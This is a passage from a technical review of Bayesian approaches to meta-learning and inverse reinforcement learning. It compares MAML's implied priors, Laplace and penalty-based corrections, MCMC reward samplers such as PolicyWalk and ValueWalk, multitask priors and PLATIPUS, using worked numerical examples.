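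The implied prior also depends on the curvature of the task's loss. If the learner has four measurements instead of one and adds up their losses, $h$ rises to 4, and five steps imply a prior variance of 2.97 instead of 0.69. Beliefs held before measuring can't depend on how many measurements are taken afterwards. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Mountain and colleagues, 2026) indexes the implied covariance matrix by task, which makes its dependence on the task's loss explicit.

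MandRIL averages over demonstrations instead of summing them, which causes the opposite problem. In the quadratic example, averaging keeps the curvature at 1 however many measurements there are, so five steps always leave 59% of the weight on $\theta$. A Bayesian with a fixed prior variance of 0.69 would also put 59% of the weight on $\theta$ after one measurement, but only 7% after twenty. For the estimate to move toward the data at the right rate, the user has to increase the number of steps as demonstrations accumulate.

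### Uncertainty about the shared parameters

The variances in the table take $\theta$ as known, which is the assumption that separates empirical from fully Bayesian inference. For a new task with data $D$, the fully Bayesian posterior is

$$p(\phi \mid D, D_{1:J}) = \int p(\phi \mid D, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D, D_{1:J})\, d\theta,$$

where $D_{1:J}$ stands for the data from the earlier tasks. Empirical Bayes uses $p(\phi \mid D, \hat\theta)$, with one estimate $\hat\theta$ in place of the average.

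Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, object that this makes intervals too narrow and uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. The double use matters less in meta-learning, because $\hat\theta$ is estimated from earlier tasks, not from the new task's data. The intervals also become less overly narrow as the number of earlier tasks grows. Suppose the prior variance is 0.69 and every task supplies one measurement with noise variance 1. Empirical Bayes gives the new task's $\phi$ a posterior variance of 0.41. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the fully Bayesian posterior variance is 0.51 after five earlier tasks and 0.41, to two decimals, after 1,000.

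This fits the view of the statistician I. J. Good, whom Polson and colleagues follow, that empirical Bayes approximates the full calculation well when there are many groups and poorly when there are few. MandRIL learned from 1,000 SpriteWorld environments, but its $\theta$ contains all the weights of a network, and 1,000 tasks determine thousands of weights much less precisely than they would a single number. Polson and colleagues also argue that modern approximations now make full Bayes possible with almost no extra computation. That seems optimistic for IRL, where evaluating each candidate reward requires planning.

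### When the loss is not quadratic

MandRIL's likelihood isn't quadratic in the rewards, even without a neural network. In the two-room example, no finite reward fits the single walk to the kitchen best, because a larger reward gap between the rooms always makes the walk more probable. A Gaussian prior on the gap, centred on zero, can still make either the 73% after one gradient step or the 98% after 20 a MAP estimate. The first result needs a variance of 3.7 and the second needs about 154.

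The corresponding posteriors are wide. Averaging over them lowers the probability that the next walk goes to the kitchen from the point estimate of 73% to 69%, and from 98% to 94% in the 20-step case. In that case, the point estimate gives the bedroom less than half the probability that the full posterior does.

For neural networks, Grant and colleagues claim that every point along the gradient path is the mode of some implicit posterior. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation for deep networks and think the adapted weights are unlikely to be a posterior mode. Both can be right because Grant and colleagues' claim is very weak. For almost any set of weights, one can construct a penalty whose gradient cancels that of the loss, and then call the penalty a prior. This gives no reason to trust the weights, since the prior was chosen afterwards to justify them.

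Researchers studying language learning disagree about what MAML stores in $\theta$. In 2025 McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to train a recurrent network on thousands of formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), sampled from a Bayesian prior that favours simple rules. They concluded that MAML had distilled this prior into the network. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000, if that language required a useful skill such as counting. If $\theta$ encoded the distribution of training tasks, the network trained on one language should have expected only that language. Goodale and colleagues conclude that MAML builds reusable mechanisms such as counters, and that the prior in the theorem need not resemble the distribution of tasks.

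McCoy and Griffiths adapted their network to each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors…"*, continued to 55 passes and report overfitting in all 56 test languages. They argue that a Bayesian learner's answer would not get worse with more computation, and that MAML gives no way to derive the right stopping point. The overfitting is consistent with the theorem for quadratic losses, where the implied prior also widens without limit as the steps continue. But it shows how much the protection against overfitting depends on a stopping time that the experimenter chose.

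### The Laplace correction

Grant and colleagues also try to recover some of what the single value leaves out. The Laplace approximation treats the quantity under the integral as a bell curve, whose area is its height multiplied by a width:

$$\int p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi \mid \theta)\,d\phi \approx p(D \mid \hat\phi)\,p(\hat\phi \mid \theta)\,\det\left(\frac{H}{2\pi}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat\phi$. In one dimension it equals $h + 1/q$, the inverse of the posterior variance. Taking logarithms adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H$ to the loss, which penalises solutions that fit only if the weights have very precise values.

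The inverse of $H$ also gives a covariance matrix, so the learner can sample different values of $\phi$. Grant and colleagues did this for a network that had learned to fit sine curves. After ten points from a new curve, the sampled functions all looked like sine curves, and they differed more from one another when the points came from only one part of the range.

For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries. It may also fail to be positive definite, which leaves the approximation undefined. Grant and colleagues therefore approximate $H$ with K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and splits each layer's block into two much smaller factors. Computing the determinant of a factor with $d$ rows takes time proportional to $d^3$. The prior's contribution to $H$ has no closed form for a general network, so they use a Gaussian with a fixed width and no longer use the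 $q$ from their derivation.

The corrected method, LLAMA, reached 49.4% accuracy on miniImageNet, where a classifier sees one labelled image from each of five new classes. MAML reached 48.7%. Both figures have 95% intervals of about 1.8 points on either side, so the experiment doesn't establish that the correction helps. LLAMA took nine hours to train, compared with five for MAML. The weight of its curvature term, chosen by cross-validation, was one millionth rather than the one half in the formula.

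Even an accurate $H$ describes the posterior only near one solution. If the demonstrations fit two quite different goals, the posterior may have two peaks, and a Gaussian around the first misses the second. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a mixture of Gaussians. LLAMA also keeps a single estimate of $\theta$.

### Writing the prior into the loss

A simpler repair is to stop relying on early stopping and add the prior to the loss. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) adapts to each task by minimising

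$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi - \theta\rVert^2.$$

The second term corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction, regardless of the task's data. It also preserves the influence of $\theta$ when adaptation runs for a long time. Without this penalty, moving $\theta$ by 1 in the earlier example changes the result of 20 steps by only 0.12, so the outer loop gets little signal for learning $\theta$.

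Unlike MAML, which differentiates through each step, this method doesn't need more memory as the number of steps grows. But Zhang and colleagues note that it relies on approximate solvers, whose errors make it less stable, and that differentiating through the steps remains more common.

A fixed prior doesn't necessarily give better predictions, either. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant times that of ridge regression, which uses the quadratic penalty. Ridge can be far worse than gradient descent, even with the best choice of $\lambda$. The two methods treat well-measured directions differently. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five steps imply a prior variance of about 0.5 where the curvature is close to zero. A fixed prior with that variance leaves a third of the weight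 on $\theta$ where the curvature is 4, while five gradient steps leave 8%.

With the penalty, someone still has to choose the shape of the prior. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) instead learn an explicit prior over a network's weights from a collection of datasets, along with an approximate posterior for each dataset.

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the quadratic penalty to rewards. Their method, MERIT-IRL, infers a reward while the demonstrator is still acting, so it has only part of one trajectory to learn from. In the notation used here, the state and action at time $t$ contribute

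$$L_t(\phi) = \gamma^t\left[-\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi - \theta\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy of a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with reward parameters $\phi$. Liu and Zhu call the second term meta-regularisation. They learn $\theta$ from related tasks: the inner problem infers each task's reward from one trajectory with the penalty in place, and the outer problem adjusts $\theta$ so that these rewards explain many other trajectories from the same tasks.

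On a new task, MERIT-IRL takes one gradient step after each observation. It completes the unfinished trajectory by running its current policy from the latest state, then compares the completed trajectory with a full run of that policy from the start. A simpler version compares only the part observed so far, so it ignores what the demonstrator may be planning to do next.

Liu and Zhu tested these choices on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that tries to hold a target speed. After a full trajectory of 1,000 steps, the average return was −215 with the penalty and −387 without it, compared with −182 for the expert. The learner came close to the expert after 400 steps with the penalty and after more than 900 without it. The simpler comparison, which does not complete the trajectory, scored −548 even with the penalty, so completing the trajectory mattered more than the penalty did. The conditions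 suited a learned prior because the 50 training tasks had target speeds between 0 and 3, and the ten test tasks had speeds between 1.5 and 2, near the middle of that range.

MERIT-IRL adds another copy of its penalty with every observation, regardless of the curvature of the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty's total weight rises from $\lambda$ at the first step towards $100\lambda$. The total weight on the observations rises at the same rate, so a longer trajectory never shifts relative weight from $\theta$ to the data, as it would under Bayes' rule.

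MERIT-IRL also returns only one reward at each step. One of Liu and Zhu's motivating cases is predicting where an armed attacker is heading, so that people can leave in time. In their simulation, the attacker takes 140 steps to reach the target. After 40 steps, the learned reward did not yet single out any goal area, and after 80 it identified the target precisely. A rescuer at step 40 would need to know which destinations were still plausible, but MERIT-IRL assigns them no probabilities.

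## Sampling the full posterior over rewards: PolicyWalk and ValueWalk

A learner can estimate the probabilities that the rescuer needs by drawing random samples of rewards from the posterior. If 300 of 1,000 sampled rewards put the attacker's goal at the station, the probability that the goal is there is about 30%. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws these samples by walking randomly through the possible rewards, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike the Laplace approximation, MCMC doesn't assume that the posterior is a single bell curve. Ramachandran and Amir used it in PolicyWalk, the first Bayesian IRL algorithm.

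### A random walk over rewards

Each step starts from a current reward $r$ and proposes a nearby reward $r'$. The algorithm solves the planning problem for $r'$, uses the resulting Q-values to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, and moves to $r'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(D \mid r')\,p(r')}{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}\right).$$

If it doesn't move, it counts the current reward again. The infeasible sum $p(D)$ divides both posteriors, so it cancels.

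In the corridor example, rewards A, B and C had likelihoods of 0.776, 0.014 and 0.250 after two lefts. A proposed move from C to A always succeeds, while a move from A to C succeeds 32% of the time, because 0.250/0.776 = 0.32. If each proposal picks one of the other two rewards at random, the walk in the long run spends 74.6% of its steps at A, 1.4% at B and 24.0% at C. These proportions are the exact posterior probabilities, and the walk reaches them without summing the likelihoods.

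PolicyWalk moves on a grid with one dimension for each state's reward. Each proposal raises or lowers one state's reward by a fixed amount $\delta$. To avoid planning from scratch each time, the algorithm stores the optimal policy for the current reward. While that policy stays optimal, raising one state's reward by $\delta$ raises the value of every other state by $\delta$ times the expected discounted number of visits from there to the changed state. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's choice, the algorithm updates the policy by policy iteration, starting from the old one. This usually takes only a few rounds because the reward has changed so little.

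Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither expert followed the Boltzmann formula, so the result doesn't depend on the demonstrator model being exactly right. In the adventure games, the Ising prior, which correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, gave better estimates than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

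### Planning for the mean reward

The learner doesn't have to plan for each sampled reward. It can average the samples state by state and plan once for the mean reward, because returns are linear in the reward. For a fixed policy $\pi$ with transition matrix $P^\pi$, the values of all states satisfy $V^\pi = r + \gamma P^\pi V^\pi$, so

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\, r.$$

Row $s$ of the inverse matrix, $w^\pi(s)$, lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state when starting from $s$. These visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

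$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s)\right] = w^\pi(s) \cdot \mathbb{E}[r].$$

This holds for every policy, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected return. The result assumes that the transition probabilities are known, that the learner's objective is to maximize expected return, and that it gets no further information about the reward while acting.

A learner that averages Q-values over the posterior can make a worse choice than one that plans for the mean reward. Suppose the learner can take a sure payment of 5 or open a door to a room with two boxes. One box is worth +10 and the other −10, and the posterior is evenly split over which is which. Under either reward, an optimal agent would know which box to take, so the Q-value of opening the door is 10, and so is the average. A learner that averages Q-values would therefore open the door, as if it were going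 to find out which box is good before choosing. But it doesn't know which box is good, so each has a mean reward of 0, and a learner that plans for the mean reward correctly takes the 5.

Averaging the weights of a neural reward can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $r(x) = b\tanh(ax)$ for an input $x$. The weights $a=2, b=1$ and $a=-2, b=-1$ give exactly the same reward, $\tanh(2x)$. If the posterior puts half its probability on each pair, the mean reward is also $\tanh(2x)$, but the mean weights are both zero, and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input. A fully Bayesian version of MandRIL would therefore have to run the network with many sampled sets of weights and average the rewards it outputs. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights does give the mean reward, because the reward is linear in them.

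MAP weights don't fix this, because they give one plausible reward and leave out the rest of the posterior. That is why the MAP learner in the corridor took an action with a negative average payoff. Ramachandran and Amir also prefer the mean to the MAP estimate when the posterior has several peaks, since the highest peak may contain little of the total probability.

### What the samples cost

MandRIL solves one planning problem per task for the starting reward and another after each inner gradient step. One pass through the 1,004 household training tasks takes 2,008 planning problems with one inner step, and 4,016 or 6,024 with the three or five steps used in the household experiments. Drawing 5,000 posterior samples per task, with one planning problem for each, takes 5.02 million, or 2,500 times the one-step count. MandRIL makes many passes, which narrows the gap, but a sampler that learns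 the shared prior must also keep resampling the tasks as the sampled prior changes.

Storing the policy, as PolicyWalk does, wouldn't save much computation here. A maximum-entropy demonstrator gives every action some probability, so any change to the differences between Q-values changes the policy at least slightly. Changing one weight of a neural reward can also change the reward in every state.

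The maximum-entropy likelihood causes a further difficulty. For $n$ demonstrations, the likelihood ratio in the acceptance rule is

$$\frac{p(D \mid r')}{p(D \mid r)} = \exp\left(\sum_{\tau \in D}\left[R'(\tau) - R(\tau)\right]\right)\left(\frac{Z(r)}{Z(r')}\right)^{n}.$$

The normaliser $Z$ depends on the reward, so unlike $p(D)$, it doesn't cancel. With four actions and 40 steps, $Z$ is a sum over about $10^{24}$ action sequences. In a small environment with known transitions, dynamic programming can compute the sum without listing the trajectories, using about as much computation as solving a planning problem. In a large or unknown environment, the learner has to estimate $Z$, and errors in the estimate can make the walk converge to the wrong distribution. MandRIL never needs the value of $Z$, because its gradient depends only on expected visits.

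The Boltzmann model has its own normaliser at each step, a sum over the available actions. Computing it takes little work once the Q-values are known, but leaving it out would badly distort the inference. Suppose we add 1 to the reward of every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Every Q-value rises by 10, and the demonstrator behaves as before. Without the normaliser, two observations with $\beta = 2$ would make the new reward $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, times as likely as the old one.

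### Slow mixing

Successive samples from a random walk are similar, so 5,000 of them may contain far less information than 5,000 independent draws. Suppose an environment has 100 states, the plausible values for each reward span a range of about 10, and PolicyWalk uses $\delta = 1$. A random walk takes about 100 moves to get 10 steps away from where it started. Only one proposal in 100 changes the reward of any given state, so a roughly independent sample takes about 10,000 proposals, even if the algorithm accepts all of them. A larger $\delta$ moves the walk farther with each accepted proposal but leads to more rejections.

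Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes quickly under a uniform prior. With $N$ states, the number of steps needed to get close to the posterior grows only as $N^2$. But the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They say this doesn't really restrict the result, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy.

Dividing the rewards by $N$ changes how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves. With $\beta$ fixed, it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $N$, so the theorem covers demonstrators who become more random as the environment grows. If $\beta$ grows with $N$ to compensate, the bound on mixing time becomes exponential in $N$. Mixing could still be fast, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The proof also treats the likelihood's normaliser as a constant, so strictly it applies to a different distribution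 from the Boltzmann posterior.

### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values instead

Getting from a reward to its Q-values requires planning, but the Bellman equation makes the reverse calculation easy. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to avoid planning altogether. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a full set of Q-values and reads off the reward that would produce them:

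$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a proposal assigns a Q-value of 10 to going left and 9 to going right. If left leads to a state whose best Q-value is 10, its immediate reward must be 10 − 9 = 1. If right leads to a state whose best Q-value is 8, its immediate reward must be 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. We can then compute the likelihood directly from the proposed Q-values and the prior from these rewards.

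The prior needs one correction. Let $\bar P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities from each state-action pair to the next under the policy that picks the highest Q-value. Then $r = (I - \gamma\bar P)Q$, and the prior density of the Q-values is

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\left((I-\gamma\bar P)Q\right)\det(I - \gamma\bar P).$$

The determinant accounts for the change in volume between the two spaces. With one state, one action and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is a tenth of the Q-value. A range of Q-values 10 wide then corresponds to a range of rewards 1 wide, so the algorithm must multiply the density by 0.1. It needs to recompute the determinant only when the best actions change. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to the samples.

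Because ValueWalk doesn't solve a planning problem at each step, the gradient of the posterior is also easy to compute once a smooth approximation replaces the maximum over actions. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes moves by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable points are lower. The ball can travel far and still end at a fairly probable point, so the algorithm accepts most proposals and successive samples are less alike.

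Bajgar and colleagues timed ValueWalk against PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the seconds each method needed to produce one effective sample, which is equivalent in information to one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
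| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals make it about 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values makes it a further 24 times as fast. At these speeds, drawing 5,000 effective samples for each of 1,004 environments with 144 states would take PolicyWalk 39 years on one machine and ValueWalk about 45 days. MandRIL's houses have many more than 144 states.

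ValueWalk's speed didn't reduce its accuracy in the case where Bajgar and colleagues could check it. They used a 3-by-3 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, where the episode ends, and −30 in the cell next to it. Using 50 steps of demonstration, they compared 1,000 ValueWalk samples with a million from PolicyWalk and found no significant difference in the distribution of any of the nine rewards.

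The posterior also contained an explanation that a point estimate would have hidden. The reward in the final corner was probably positive, but it could have been mildly negative. In that case, the other cells had to be negative too, and the demonstrator was going to the corner to end the episode and escape them. This possibility matters if a learner transfers the demonstrator's "goal" to a different environment, because a demonstrator who was escaping may not have wanted to reach any particular place.

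For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that outputs Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. With 15 demonstrations, ValueWalk performed nearly as well as the expert, and it needed fewer demonstrations to reach that level than AVRIL, a variational method. As the number of demonstrations grew, it also predicted the expert's held-out actions better and with more confidence. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

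The continuous version is further from the exact posterior than the grid version. Its formula for the posterior leaves out the volume correction, and in these experiments it estimated each expected future value from the single next state in the recording. It chose the action with the highest median Q-value. In the two-box example, it would therefore open the door, which has a Q-value of 10 under both rewards. Planning for the mean reward would be safer but requires another round of reinforcement learning.

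ValueWalk also works best when the reward has as many free parameters as there are Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues note that state values should be sampled instead if the reward depends only on the state, so that the dimensions match. The mismatch is a bigger problem when the reward is built from six features, because almost any set of Q-values that ValueWalk could propose for 100 states would imply a reward that no combination of those features can produce. PolicyWalk can instead sample the six feature weights directly. If the goal must be one of ten places, neither method is necessary, because the learner can solve ten planning problems and apply Bayes' rule exactly.

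Both algorithms remain in use for small problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a learner that repeatedly chose where to request the next demonstration. The learner used PolicyWalk in a structured environment and ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward. After each new demonstration, it discarded its old samples and drew 200 to 1,000 new ones, depending on the environment. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues judged the posterior of their faster method, QVIRL, against ValueWalk's samples. They acknowledged that MCMC has trouble with high-dimensional problems, even without planning.

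### Replacing planning with stored examples

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning in a different way. Their method assumes a collection of earlier tasks in which both the demonstrations and the rewards are known. Clinical notes, for example, may record what a doctor was trying to achieve as well as the treatment given. To evaluate a candidate reward $R$, the method looks at what earlier demonstrators with similar rewards did:

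$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K'(R, R_j)\,K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the stored state-action pairs, and the kernels $K$ and $K'$ fall towards zero as their two arguments get further apart. The estimated likelihood is high if people with rewards close to $R$ often took similar actions in similar states. An MCMC algorithm can then sample from the posterior without computing any new Q-values.

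Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the rewards equivalent to the true one as data accumulate. In a gridworld and a simulated sepsis-treatment task, it concentrated with fewer new demonstrations than other Bayesian methods. The stored examples must cover the space of rewards densely enough that some are close to each candidate, which becomes much harder as the reward gains dimensions. MandRIL's setting differs because its learner gets earlier demonstrations without the rewards behind them.

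### Learning the prior from many tasks

Eight years before MandRIL, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) presented a fully Bayesian way to learn a prior over rewards. Each task's reward comes from an unknown prior. The learner starts with a distribution over possible priors and updates it using demonstrations from all the tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf contrast this approach with empirical Bayes.

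Their first model assumes demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational and also infers $\beta$ for each task. It restricts rewards to non-negative numbers that sum to one, which fixes the scale of the reward so the learner can separate it from $\beta$.

The simplest algorithm for this model draws a prior at random, draws a reward for every task from it, and weights the whole draw by how well it explains all the demonstrations together:

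$$q^{(k)} \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} p\left(D_m \mid r_m^{(k)}, \beta_m^{(k)}\right).$$

A draw gets substantial weight only if it suits every task. If one random reward in ten explained any given task well, only one draw in $10^{20}$ would explain 20 tasks well. Longer demonstrations make this worse because fewer rewards fit each of them, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the algorithm very inefficient when demonstrations were long. An MCMC version can keep a good reward for one task while searching for a better reward for another task.

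Their second model reverses the order of inference. They consider the Boltzmann formula awkward and hard to justify, and think it more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The learner first infers a posterior over policies from the recorded actions, without reference to any reward. For each sampled policy, it then finds the rewards under which that policy would lose less than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy, and averages over a prior on $\varepsilon$. With a finite list of candidate rewards, the learner can solve one planning problem for each and reuse the solutions for every sampled policy.

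For such a list, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that using $K$ sampled policies causes an expected error in the values of at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 10,000 policies, the bound is about 0.7, while values can reach 20. The bound doesn't apply to an infinite set of rewards, such as those a neural network can express.

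The experiments were small, and included a chain of five states and randomly generated environments with up to 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration of each. In the random environments, the MCMC version of the first model did better than PolicyWalk and better than a sampler that assumed a single reward for all tasks. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, as one would hope from a learned prior, while the single-reward sampler slowly got worse. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) later applied inferring policies before rewards to groups of agents, to separate what each agent wants for itself from how much it cares about the others.

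In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim look for tasks that share exactly the same reward. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. A trajectory joins an existing group with prior probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\kappa$. The algorithm alternates between reassigning trajectories to groups and updating each group's reward with a gradient-guided MCMC step.

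The earlier tasks then supply a prior for a new one. After $M$ trajectories, with $n_k$ of them in group $k$ and a base prior $p_0$ for new rewards, it is

$$p(r) = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+M}\,p_0(r) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\kappa+M}\,\delta(r - r_k),$$

where $\delta(r-r_k)$ puts all its probability on the reward $r_k$. With $\kappa = 1$ and groups of 6, 4 and 2 trajectories, the known rewards get 46%, 31% and 15%, and the remaining 8% goes to something new. The learner averages this prior over many sampled groupings, so it also takes account of doubt about the groups themselves. If a new demonstrator does something that none of the known rewards explains, the probability of a new reward rises. MandRIL has no equivalent signal.

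Choi and Kim approximate that signal by replacing the base prior with the single reward that best explains the new trajectory. Bayes' rule would instead average the likelihood over the base prior. The best reward usually fits far better than the average one, so the approximation overestimates the probability of novelty.

Their tests used a grid of 64 cells, a driving simulator and the game *Mario Bros*. In the driving simulator, three drivers with different styles provided three trajectories each, and the reward had six features. On a new trajectory from one of the drivers, the grouped model lost 0.30 to 0.32 in value, depending on its base prior, compared with 0.41 for Bayesian IRL on that trajectory alone. In *Mario Bros*, with eight features and 12 trajectories from four players, the grouped model found five groups. It grouped one coin collector's run with the expert's and split another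 player's runs in two, but otherwise it recovered the players' styles.

Xu and colleagues cite both of these multi-task methods and say that MandRIL differs because it aims to learn new tasks, not to explain the training tasks. This understates Choi and Kim's work, which used earlier trajectories to infer the reward behind a new one. A larger difference is that Choi and Kim's rewards rely on a handful of hand-chosen features, whereas MandRIL learns rewards from images and can transfer what it learns to new houses.

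The same kind of model is still difficult to fit. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built a version for a grid of 100 cells with 16 yes-or-no features. Given 20 trajectories from two types of demonstrator, it grouped the trajectories perfectly after 500 rounds of sampling, which took 134 seconds. But when they compared eight settings after only 300 rounds, five gave the same wrong number of groups and the same mediocre score. Agreement between settings therefore didn't show that the sampler had reached the posterior.

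Perfect grouping didn't mean the rewards were right, either. Katupilla and Lakshminath say they recovered the reward weights accurately, but report an average distance of 1.355 between the true and inferred weights after scaling them to length one. Two perpendicular vectors of length one are 1.414 apart, so by that measure the inferred rewards barely resembled the true ones.

With three types of demonstrator, the grouping score fell to 0.58 or below because the trajectories overlapped too much. Random grouping scores 0 on this scale, and perfect grouping scores 1. The default grid had no blue objects, so a demonstrator who liked blue and disliked red could show only the dislike of red.

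Splitting the two-type problem across eight processors made sampling 4.79 times as fast but reduced the grouping score from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor updated its own copy of the rewards, and the program wrongly treated slightly different copies as separate groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating the rewards in one place, which should fix that particular problem.

These groups would be a poor prior for household tasks even with faster sampling. "Take the cup to the bedroom" and "take the cup to the kitchen" have different rewards, so the model would put them in different groups and share nothing between them, although both require the learner to recognise a cup. MandRIL's starting weights can capture what the tasks have in common. A Bayesian counterpart needs a posterior over the network's weights, which has thousands of dimensions instead of six or eight.

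## PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML: distributions over network weights

A Markov chain would take very long to explore that many dimensions. Two methods from 2018, PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML, instead produce a handful of different networks, each reached in a few gradient steps from a learned starting point, as in MAML. Ideally, if five demonstrations fit both "take the cup to the bedroom" and "take the cup to the bed", some of the networks would reward the bedroom and others the bed. Both teams tested their methods on curves and images, and the Bayesian MAML team also trained policies for simulated robots, but neither tried to infer a reward.

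### PLATIPUS: noise before the gradient steps

Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, present PLATIPUS. All three also worked on MandRIL. Where MAML has a single starting point $\theta$, PLATIPUS has a Gaussian distribution over starting points, with a learned mean $\mu$ and a learned variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. On a new task, the learner samples a start and then adapts it:

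$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu - \gamma_p \nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}(\mu),\ \sigma^2\right), \qquad \phi = \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}(\theta).$$

Repeating this with new noise gives another network. The second step is ordinary MAML, so each $\phi$ is a MAP estimate, and all the variation between networks comes from $\theta$. Finn and colleagues call this a crude approximation. To compensate, they shift the centre of the noise towards the new task's data, using a learned step size $\gamma_p$.

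Training has to find out how much noise is useful. If the learner minimised only the error on held-out data, it would have little reason to keep any. PLATIPUS therefore uses a second distribution, $q$, which it centres by taking a gradient step on the held-out data. In training, it samples $\theta$ from $q$, adapts it to the first group of data, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}(\phi) + \text{KL}\left(q(\theta \mid D^{\text{test}})\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D^{\text{tr}})\right).$$

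The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$, the distribution that the learner must use on a new task, without held-out data. Suppose the first group of data fits two goals. In each training task, $q$ can concentrate near the right goal because the held-out data reveal it. The KL penalty then makes $p$ wide enough to cover both goals. Under the MAP approximation for $\phi$, the negative of this loss is a lower bound on the log-probability of the held-out data, so the method counts as variational inference.

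One weakness is that the spread of the samples depends on the number of gradient steps. In the earlier quadratic example, with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step brings the samples 10% closer together. If $\theta$ has variance 1, then $\phi$ has variance 0.81 after one step, 0.35 after five and 0.015 after 20. Exact Bayesian inference with the same prior and one measurement would give 0.5. Training can choose a $\sigma^2$ that gives the right spread for a fixed number of steps, but MandRIL can train with one step and then take 20 on a new task, which would remove nearly all of the spread here. The samples correctly keep their noise in directions that the data don't constrain.

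PLATIPUS is also not fully Bayesian about the shared parameters. It draws a new $\theta$ for every task, but uses point estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The variation in $\theta$ describes how tasks differ, so it would remain however many training tasks there were, whereas uncertainty about the shared parameters would shrink with more tasks. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) builds on an objective from Ravi and Beatson (2019) that includes terms for both. It fits a Gaussian over each task's $\phi$ and adds a separate KL term for a distribution over $\theta$, although the objective is still minimised over $\theta$.

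### Three readings of the same faces

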